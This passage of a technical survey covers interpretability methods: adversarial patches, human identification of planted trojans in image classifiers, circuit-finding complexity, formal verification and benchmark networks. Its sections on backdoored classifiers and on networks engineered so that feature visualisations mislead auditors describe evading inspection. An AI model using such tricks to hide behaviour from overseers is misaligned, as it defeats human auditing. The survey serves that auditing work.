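They also questioned the value of fluency, because adding a fluency penalty to GCG made the search less successful and didn't significantly change how interpretable people found the prompts. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly better than GCG's. But there were only three raters, one of whom was an author of the paper, and they could see an explanation of the latent and examples from the dataset. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt fits a known pattern, not whether someone could discover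 the pattern from the prompt alone.

### Patches that change a classification

A search can also look for inputs that make a network give the wrong answer, rather than inputs that activate a unit. Ordinary adversarial examples do this by changing pixels in ways people can't interpret. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, produced more recognisable changes by searching through the internal activations of BigGAN, an image generator. The generator turns each set of activations into a patch that covers a sixteenth of the target image.

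If $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activations and $P(\delta)$ is the resulting patch, the basic search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[-\log p\big(y\mid x\text{ with }t(P(\delta))\text{ at }l\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\delta)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the wrong class, and the average is over photographs $x$, transformations $t$ and positions $l$. The last term is total variation. Because one patch has to work in many situations, it can't depend on the details of a single image. Optional terms make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class. If the target class is "fly", for example, a patch that looks like a fly would be uninformative.

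One search found patches that made a network classify bees as flies, and these patches contained colourful circles. To test whether the circles caused the error, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence that the image showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly.

This test matters because a synthetic patch may also contain patterns that people don't notice. If a natural object has the same effect, those patterns are less likely to explain it. Gao and colleagues similarly used a circuit to predict a bracket-counting failure. However, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most of their attacks and displayed the six most successful of 50 test images, so their examples don't show how often such predictions succeed. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

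### Can people identify a planted trojan?

Researchers usually don't know a network's real flaws, so they can't check whether an optimised image has revealed one. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 known flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier by adding altered or mislabelled images to its training data. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present.

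| Trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked on test images |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers used nine methods to synthesise or select images that might reveal each trigger, and showed people the ten best results for each trojan. A thousand people took part, with a separate group of 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

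On average, no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. The most successful were adversarial patches made with a generator, a related method that selected natural images, and one version of feature visualisation applied to the output class. Visualising internal neurons associated with the class was less effective. No method worked well for style triggers.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which an improved patch generator from Yun and colleagues beat the previous record success rate of 49%. Yun and colleagues also identified all four of the network's secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), as did Nicolson, using a method that tests named concepts without synthesising images. Both methods can use a comparison with a clean network, which would not normally be available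 for a model with unknown flaws. Style triggers remained difficult.

Maximising a class logit can fail to reveal a trojan. In their competition entry, Tagade and Rumbelow found that the strongest images tended to show ordinary features of the class, which obscured the trojan. If adding more insect features raises the cicada logit further than adding a fork, the trojan's trigger, the optimised image need not contain a fork.

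These tests are easier than real debugging because training tends to make trojans unusually strong associations, and because the participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list. But there were only 12 trojans, and a method that fails to reveal them may still be useful for other purposes.

### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. Suppose $F$ is a unit that detects feathers and $D$ is one that detects donuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during a visualisation search. The deceptive unit computes

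$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $k$ is very large. On natural images the first term is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During the search the second term is zero, so gradient ascent produces a donut.

The classifier is easy to train because the search starts from noise and never reaches a natural-looking image. Geirhos and colleagues used this trick to replace every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a second trick that needed no classifier, adding units that are inactive on natural images but switch on at the much higher activations that visualisation reaches. All 512 units in one layer of another network then produced almost the same image, and accuracy didn't change.

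Both tricks require access to the weights, so they matter most when an auditor has to rely on a network someone else supplied. To see whether unmodified networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes natural images and visualisations of the same class. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation's activations were no more similar to those of natural images from its class than the activations of two unrelated natural images are to each other. The similarity rose only in later layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence for this covers one visualisation method and the output classes of one network.

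The proofs concern what a perfect search could reveal. Suppose two units each take a number between 0 and 1 as input, and both output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. One unit's output stays near 0 until the input is almost 1, while the other's rises close to 1 as soon as the input leaves 0. A search for the inputs that produce the strongest and weakest responses gives the same result for both units, but at an input of 0.5, one outputs nearly 0 and the other nearly 1.

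Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Let $f$ be a unit's response, and suppose we know its highest and lowest values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and an input that produces each. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

For neural networks in general, no way of using this information guarantees a smaller worst-case error, or even a correct answer to whether a new input's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if we know that the function is piecewise linear or that it never decreases. Guarantees become possible under much stronger assumptions, such as that the function is linear and its input is a single number.

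These are worst-case results, so they don't show that visualisations usually mislead in trained networks. They also cover only the extreme inputs, but researchers can collect several visualisations and compare them with real examples. Olah and colleagues had already written that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods.

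One response is Tagade and Rumbelow's method, which uses weak regularisation and aims for images that follow more natural paths through the network. But Geirhos and colleagues say that passing their check would not prove that a visualisation is trustworthy.

### Reading the pattern from the weights

Some networks have a structure that makes the search unnecessary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two linear functions of the input together instead of applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The response in any chosen output direction is then

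$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where the matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Among inputs of a fixed length, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the strongest response.

For a response of $2x_1x_2$, the eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. An input search that allowed negative values would find either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), up to length, depending on where it started. The two eigenvectors with their eigenvalues instead give the exact response to every input:

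$$2x_1x_2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Pearce and colleagues applied this to small networks that classify handwritten digits and clothes. The main eigenvectors for a digit showed its characteristic strokes, and the researchers used eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples. In another test, they trained a bilinear network to recognise images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They recovered the pattern from a single eigenvector, without using the training images.

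Networks trained without regularisation had less readable eigenvectors, which focused on a few outlying pixels. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Finding them involved no input search, so the odd pixels reflected what the network had learned. A regulariser that removed such details from an ordinary visualisation could therefore hide a real flaw in the network.

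The exact formula applies to one bilinear layer, and these image classifiers had only one. Most networks use other nonlinear functions and have many layers, so researchers can't use the formula to find their strongest inputs.

### From the strongest input to ordinary behaviour

Running an optimised input through the network can confirm that it drives the unit, but the input may reveal little about what drives the unit on ordinary data. Many kinds of prompt activated Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron at levels up to 5, and phrases about examples dominated only above that. A researcher who saw only the strongest prompts would think the neuron was more specialised than it is. Looking at real inputs across several activation levels can correct this impression.

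The optimised input also doesn't show how the network computes the response. One prompt that strongly activated the neuron contained "example f.ie.", which led Thompson and colleagues to suspect that the circuitry feeding the neuron responds to both "example" and "i.e.". To test this, a researcher would have to intervene on components of that circuitry.

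## What can be proved about the search and its answers

A search for a circuit can fail because the method is poor or because no method could solve the problem quickly. It is hard to tell which by experiment, but sometimes possible by proof. Other proofs show how small a circuit really is, or guarantee that it stays faithful on untested inputs.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified questions about circuits by how quickly the computation needed to answer them grows with network size. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a separate part, and required the circuit to match the network's output exactly. They distinguished local questions, which concern given inputs, from global questions, which concern every possible input.

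Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. For example, the question "Does a circuit of at most 100 neurons give the network's output on this input?" is in NP, because running a proposed circuit once shows whether it works. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

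The question about a circuit of limited size is NP-complete. The proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a group of people includes $k$ who all know one another. It builds a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. On the chosen input, every person neuron outputs 1. A pair neuron adds the outputs of its two person neurons and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both of them are. The output neuron switches on if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons are active.

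For $k=3$, the output needs three pairs. A circuit of eight neurons has room for the input, the output, three pairs and three people, and three people make up three pairs only if they all know one another. So a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the puzzle about acquaintances quickly.

This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also looked for features that might make the problem easy when kept small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to a feature if some algorithm solves it in time that, for each fixed value of the feature, grows as a power of the problem's size, with the same power for every value. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm. Finding a small circuit is W[1]-hard with respect to the network's depth, its largest weight, the size of the circuit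 and several other features.

Global questions are harder still, because checking a proposed circuit means considering every input. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, ...?" The table below also includes the classes coNP and #P. When the answer to a coNP problem is no, there is a counterexample that an algorithm can check quickly. In a #P problem, the task is to count the solutions.

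| Question | For a given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most $u$ neurons give the network's output? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that overlaps with every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
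| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Not known |

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the search much easier. For the smallest faithful circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and efficient algorithms that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of efficient algorithm that use randomness or sometimes fail. These results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

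Changing the question helps more. The problem in the last row of the table requires much less than finding the smallest circuit, and is tractable for a given input. The robustness question becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the set of suspected neurons is small. Researchers could also use SAT solvers for the NP-complete questions. These programs solve a well-studied logic problem, and often work well in practice despite its worst-case difficulty.

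These results apply to learned masks as well as to greedy removal, because they concern the problem rather than a particular algorithm. Each step of a search with continuous masks takes little compute, but no training run of polynomial length is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

The proofs establish much less about a typical trained network, because they use networks that encode puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a structure that makes the search easy, but they think the experimental evidence is against it, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is indirect, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

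### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, and illustrate them with a toy network that has six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines its parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

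Equal values cancel, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example that fails the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six parts: $v_1$ is needed, $v_6$ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$: $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
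| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2,v_4$: a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | None: $v_1$ alone meets the strongest requirement |

A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with very few tests. It puts the parts in order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. It keeps halving the gap between a removal that works and one that doesn't, until the two differ by a single part. Removing that part breaks the circuit, but the search doesn't show whether removing any of the other remaining parts would too.

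| Search | What it guarantees | Tests for $n$ parts | Tests for 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | Order $\log n$ | About 15 |
| One greedy pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Order $n$ | 32,000 |
| Repeated greedy passes until nothing changes | A locally minimal circuit | Order $n^2$ | Up to about 512 million |

The last column uses the approximate number of edges in GPT-2 small. A single greedy pass, as in ACDC, may keep a part that becomes removable later in the pass. Repeating the pass fixes this, but can still stop short of a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues show why with a network that computes

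$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. At $x=1$ the three terms are 1, −1 and 1, and the output is 1. Removing the first term gives 0, removing the second gives 2, and removing the third gives 0. Every single removal changes the output, so greedy search keeps all three terms. Removing the first two together would have left the output unchanged.

Learned masks can escape this trap because they all change at once. Suppose a search starts with all three masks at 1 and minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on their sum. The second mask falls to 0 because its term only counteracts the others. The first and third terms are identical on these inputs, so their masks settle at about one half each, and which one is kept depends on the rounding. The numbers of tests in the table apply only to discrete search, and there is no comparable guarantee for what gradient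 descent finds.

If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a single pass of greedy search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit. Some part of the final circuit would then lie outside the smaller one. When the search tested that part, the smaller circuit was still entirely present, so by monotonicity the circuit would have stayed faithful without the part, and the search would have removed it. The usual measures of faithfulness are not monotonic in general. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding one of the heads that push against the right name can make an accurate circuit inaccurate.

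Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a group of parts a blocking set if every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If a behaviour needs part 3 and either part 1 or part 2, the blocking sets include {3} and {1, 2}. The smallest selections with at least one part from each set are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which are also the smallest circuits. In practice, the search collects only small blocking sets, with up to three parts in the experiments. The smallest selection with at least one part from each collected set gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and if that selection is faithful, it is the smallest circuit. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as the bound. Finding the smallest selection is NP-complete, though modern solvers often handle it well.

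### From sampled inputs to whole regions

An ordinary test of faithfulness covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to cover a continuous region, such as all the images made by changing each pixel of a photograph by up to a small amount. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the difference between their outputs stays below a tolerance $\delta$ everywhere in the region $\mathcal{Z}$:

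$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for all } z\in\mathcal{Z}.$$

For networks built from ReLU units, a verifier can in principle settle this exactly. In practice it usually computes bounds on the outputs, which is faster. If the largest difference the bounds allow is below $\delta$, the circuit is proved faithful. Otherwise it may still be faithful, because the bounds may be too loose.

Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of the greedy search on small image classifiers. The sampled version tested each removal on sampled inputs, and the certified version accepted a removal only if the verifier could prove that the circuit stayed faithful throughout the region. The second column shows the percentage of circuits from the sampled version that stayed faithful throughout the region. For the certified version, this is 100% by construction.

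| Data | Sampled circuits faithful throughout the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
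| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

Keeping one to three more parts on average was enough to make the circuits robust. The sampled search had apparently removed a few parts that mattered only for inputs slightly different from the ones it tested.

They did the same for ablation, requiring the circuit to work for every set of values that the removed parts could take as the input varies over a region. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. The certified circuits were about the same size, but took up to 90 minutes to find.

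Combining the two requirements also makes faithfulness monotonic if the region for the removed parts includes the region for the inputs and permits any mixture of activations from different inputs within it. Returning a part to a faithful circuit then can't make it unfaithful, because the test already covered the value this restores. Adversarial parameter decomposition imposes a similar requirement, but it uses gradient ascent, which can find a damaging combination but can't prove that none exists.

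In principle, a verifier could also check a finished circuit that came from learned masks, but scale is the main obstacle. The certified circuits had between about 5 and 66 parts. Hadad and colleagues write that the best verifiers can handle models with around a million parameters but still have major difficulties with transformers. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million parameters.

### More than one answer

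More than one circuit can meet every requirement. The six-part XOR network has only 64 possible circuits, so they can be checked by hand. Sixteen are perfectly faithful, and of these, eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal, and one is the smallest. A network can also have more than one smallest circuit. In the ReLU example, the first and third terms each reproduce the output on their own.

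A circuit specifies only where the computation happens. Deciding what its parts compute adds a second source of ambiguity. Starting from an algorithm, as DAS does, doesn't remove this ambiguity, because almost any algorithm can fit any network if the map from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complicated.

Researchers have enumerated every candidate explanation for very small networks trained on logical functions. They found ambiguity at every stage: several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit had several possible interpretations, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted several parts of the network. They concluded that the usual criteria don't single out one explanation, and that whether this matters depends on what the explanation is used for.

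Sometimes it doesn't matter which description of a circuit we choose. In the circuit made of $v_2$ and $v_4$, we could say that $v_2$ represents whether $x_1$ is 1 and $v_4$ represents whether the inputs differ. We could also say that $v_2$ represents whether $x_1$ is 0 and $v_4$ represents whether the inputs match, with 0 meaning "yes" in both cases. The two descriptions predict the same output after any change to either part, so they differ only in wording. Adolfi and colleagues take a similarly pragmatic view of explanation in general. They want circuits that describe a network briefly and let people predict or control it precisely, and several circuits could do that equally well.

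But the five subset-minimal circuits make different predictions. In the full XOR network, reversing the output of any one part reverses the final answer. The circuit containing only $v_1$ predicts this correctly for $v_1$, but implies that reversing $v_2$ would change nothing. The circuit of $v_2$ and $v_4$ wrongly implies the same about $v_1$. Each circuit is right only about the parts it contains. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know about the other parts, so the ambiguity is harmless only if the circuits agree about the interventions that person might make. Testing this means changing parts outside the circuit while the rest of the network is intact, whereas the usual test of faithfulness ablates them all together.

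### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Verification fixes the circuit and varies its input. A separate problem is that the search may return a different circuit when researchers replace a few of the examples they searched with. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this for any combination of up to $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of examples in the dataset.

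Their method can use any circuit search as its starting point:

1. It makes 1,000 random copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability $p$.
2. It runs the search on every copy and counts how often each part of the network appears in the resulting circuit.
3. It keeps a part if the search includes it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, and rejects the part if the search excludes it that consistently.
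4. It abstains on the remaining parts and leaves them out of the circuit.

The 1,000 copies give only an estimate of the probability in step 3, so the method uses a lower bound on that probability. The guarantee then holds with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee works because a changed example has no effect on a copy from which it has been deleted. With $r$ changes, all the affected examples are missing from a copy with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore lower a part's probability of inclusion by at most $1-p^r$. A part that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula that Anani and colleagues use:

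$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

With their usual settings for images, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, this gives $r=1$, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. At the same threshold, a guarantee covering changes to 59 examples would require deleting about 99% of the examples from each copy. This is feasible only with a large dataset, since the search still needs enough examples.

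Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decision to keep or reject a part can't change. The argument above supports only the claim that a majority survives. Suppose the search includes a part 96% of the time, and someone adds an example whose presence always makes the search drop that part. The new probability is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 58%. That is still a majority, but it is below the threshold, so running the whole procedure again would lead to an abstention.

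Anani and colleagues kept the total time for the 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that of a single run by reusing the forward and backward passes. Their methods score each part and keep the highest-scoring ones, so most of the work on an example can be reused from one copy to another. The guarantee would also cover learned masks, but each copy would need its own training run. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes on GPT-2 small, so 1,000 such runs would take about 32 days on one GPU.

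On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to get every answer right, while the ordinary attribution circuit needed 30%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits for ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. The image results are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would therefore score 100%. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits were clearly not reproducing what the network does.

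Stability also doesn't guarantee completeness. If a behaviour can use either of two interchangeable edges, and the sample determines which one the search picks, each edge might appear in half of the runs. The method would then abstain on both and leave them out, even though the behaviour needs at least one.

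## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

A circuit can be small, faithful and stable without being the mechanism the network uses, and in an ordinary trained network, researchers have no known mechanism to compare it with. If they build the mechanism into a network, they can identify exactly which parts a search missed and which it wrongly included.

### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a transformer-like programming language. An operation that treats each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and orders the layers so that each variable is computed before another operation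 uses it.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of the tokens so far that are the letter x. For "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The first step becomes an MLP, and the other two become a single attention head. Because attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention, the compiled network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction.

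The correct circuit follows from the program. If we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, the network has 23 edges, and the behaviour needs five of them.

| Edge in the circuit | What it carries | What happens if it carries zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the MLP | Which token is at each position | The MLP can't tell which tokens are x |
| MLP to the head's value | The marks | The head outputs 0 everywhere |
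| Input to the head's query | The current position | The head averages over all positions |
| Input to the head's key | The position of every token | The head averages over all positions |
| Head to the output | The fraction | The output is 0 everywhere |

In the third and fourth cases, the answer for "x a c x" is 2/5 at every position, because the average also includes a marker at the start of the sequence. A search that finds only the path carrying the marks therefore misses part of the mechanism.

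Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on this program and on a list-reversing program that compiles to a three-layer transformer. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. They used zero ablation, which suits compiled networks better than trained ones because a variable's dimensions hold zeros until some layer writes to them. Counterfactual ablation would be a poor choice for the letter program because any two inputs of the same length have the same positions, so a search could cut the query and key edges without changing the output.

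With the first settings for the list program, the search could easily remove too few edges or too many. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 they had used for the letter program, and the run still took under five minutes. But when a network's mechanism is unknown, a researcher can't compare the result with the correct one to see whether the penalty was too weak or too strong.

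Conmy and colleagues used the same two programs in 2023 when they compared ACDC with subnetwork probing. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two methods had very similar scores in those early comparisons, which covered only a few tasks. Tests on two tiny programs can reveal a broken method, but they aren't enough to rank several good ones.

### Networks trained to hold a known circuit

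Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more like trained networks by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the compiled version's. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled version had a separate dimension for every possible position. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of how the network sorted.

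Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the program internally. They assign each MLP and attention head in the compiled network to a part of the new one, then train the new network with three losses:

1. They copy a variable's value from one input to another in the compiled network, do the same with the matching part of the new network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
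2. They copy a value from another input into a part that has no counterpart in the program, and penalise any change from the correct answer.
3. They run the new network normally and penalise wrong answers.

Training with the first and third losses is an existing method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the second to stop the network from using parts outside the planned circuit. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the new network adds up the outputs of three nodes,

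$$a(x)=3x+2,\qquad u(x)=x,\qquad v(x)=-x,$$

of which only $a$ belongs to the planned circuit. The answers are correct, and swapping $a$ has exactly the predicted effect, because $u$ and $v$ cancel. The older method would accept this network even though changing $u$ alone changes the answer. The second loss penalises it.

The benchmark contains 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues gave the Tracr-based networks up to four heads per layer, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They trained the 16 main networks until every swap in the validation data had the intended result. Compared with the compiled versions, these networks have weights distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network, and their circuits seemed harder for ACDC to find.

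Parts outside the planted circuits can still affect a network's output. In the 16 main networks, replacing the value of one outside part with its value on another input usually changed no answers, and never changed more than 9% of them. But in one case, setting a single outside part to zero changed every answer. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, although many researchers also consider zero ablation unreliable. Replacing all the outside parts at once with means or zeros sharply reduced accuracy in some networks. In one, only 28.9% of the outputs stayed within 0.1 of their original values. A search that scored circuits by this kind of ablation could reject the planted one.

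### How the methods scored

Because the right edges are known, every circuit a search returns has two error rates:

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{circuit edges found}}{\text{all circuit edges}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{other edges included}}{\text{all other edges}}.$$

In the letter-counting network, a search that returned six edges, four of them correct, would have a true positive rate of 4/5 and a false positive rate of 2/18. Both rates depend on how strict the search is. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran each method at many levels of strictness, by changing ACDC's threshold or the size penalty on learned masks, and plotted one rate against the other. They scored each method by the area under this curve (AUROC), which is 1 if some setting returns exactly the right edges and about 0.5 if the method ranks edges at random.

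A high AUROC doesn't mean a researcher would choose the right setting. A method with a high AUROC can also include many wrong edges when the circuit is a small part of the graph. If 20 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, a false positive rate of 5% adds 49 wrong edges.

| Method | Result on the 16 main networks |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Best overall, though not on every network |
| Attribution averaged over several gradients | No significant difference from ACDC |
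| Learned masks on edges | Significantly worse than ACDC, but not significantly different from averaged attribution |
| Learned masks on nodes | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Attribution from a single gradient | Poor |

The gap between ACDC and node masks had a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size of 0.742. The effect size means that a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen node-mask score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. But Gupta and colleagues scored circuits by their edges, which puts node masks at a disadvantage because they can't keep one of a node's edges and remove another. ACDC also beat edge masks, which don't have this limitation.

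Gupta and colleagues suggest that the way they trained the networks may explain this. They found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked. Small gradients would hinder mask learning and single-gradient attribution, but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. Averaged attribution also uses gradients and did well, so small gradients can't be the whole explanation. Still, ACDC's lead over learned masks may be partly specific to these networks and not carry over to ordinary ones.

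Gupta and colleagues also conclude that averaged attribution is as good as ACDC, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good, especially with 16 networks. The comparison did not include Edge Pruning; the most similar method tested was subnetwork probing with edge masks. In one network, ACDC did worse than every other method except single-gradient attribution, and they left explaining this to future work.

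### Toy models for parameter decomposition

Researchers have tested parameter decomposition on small trained networks whose mechanisms they believe they know. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution-based method (APD) with three such tests, and reported that it recovered the true mechanisms up to a small error. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the tests with stochastic parameter decomposition and added two harder ones.

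The simplest network has to reproduce its input after squeezing it into fewer numbers:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

The network has five inputs and two hidden numbers, so $W$ has two rows and five columns. The network can store all five inputs in superposition because only a few are active at a time. Each column of $W$ matters only when its input is active. The true parts are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

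Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method 20 subcomponents. Fifteen shrank to almost nothing, and the other five matched the columns of $W$. The cosine similarity between each true column and the most similar learned column averaged 1.000, and the learned columns were on average 0.993 times as long as the true ones. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten hidden numbers, these figures were 1.000 and 1.010. The pieces from APD were only about 0.9 times as long as the true columns. Part of APD's loss penalises the size of components' weights to keep them simple, which shrinks them, so other components have to make up the difference.

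The first new test inserts an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the two uses of $W$. The network needs the identity matrix for every input but each column of $W$ for only some inputs, which makes the test harder for a method that assumes a fixed number of active parts. The stochastic method found five pieces for $W$ and two that add up to the identity matrix. APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

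| Toy model | Stochastic method | APD |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs squeezed into fewer dimensions | Correct directions, lengths within about 1% | Lengths about 10% too small |
| The same with an identity matrix | Correct directions, lengths within about 3% | Failed |
| 100 functions computed with 50 neurons | One piece per function in the first matrix, one joint mechanism in the second | About 100 separate parts in the second matrix |
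| The same computation spread over several layers | Similar results with two and three layers | Struggled with more than two layers |

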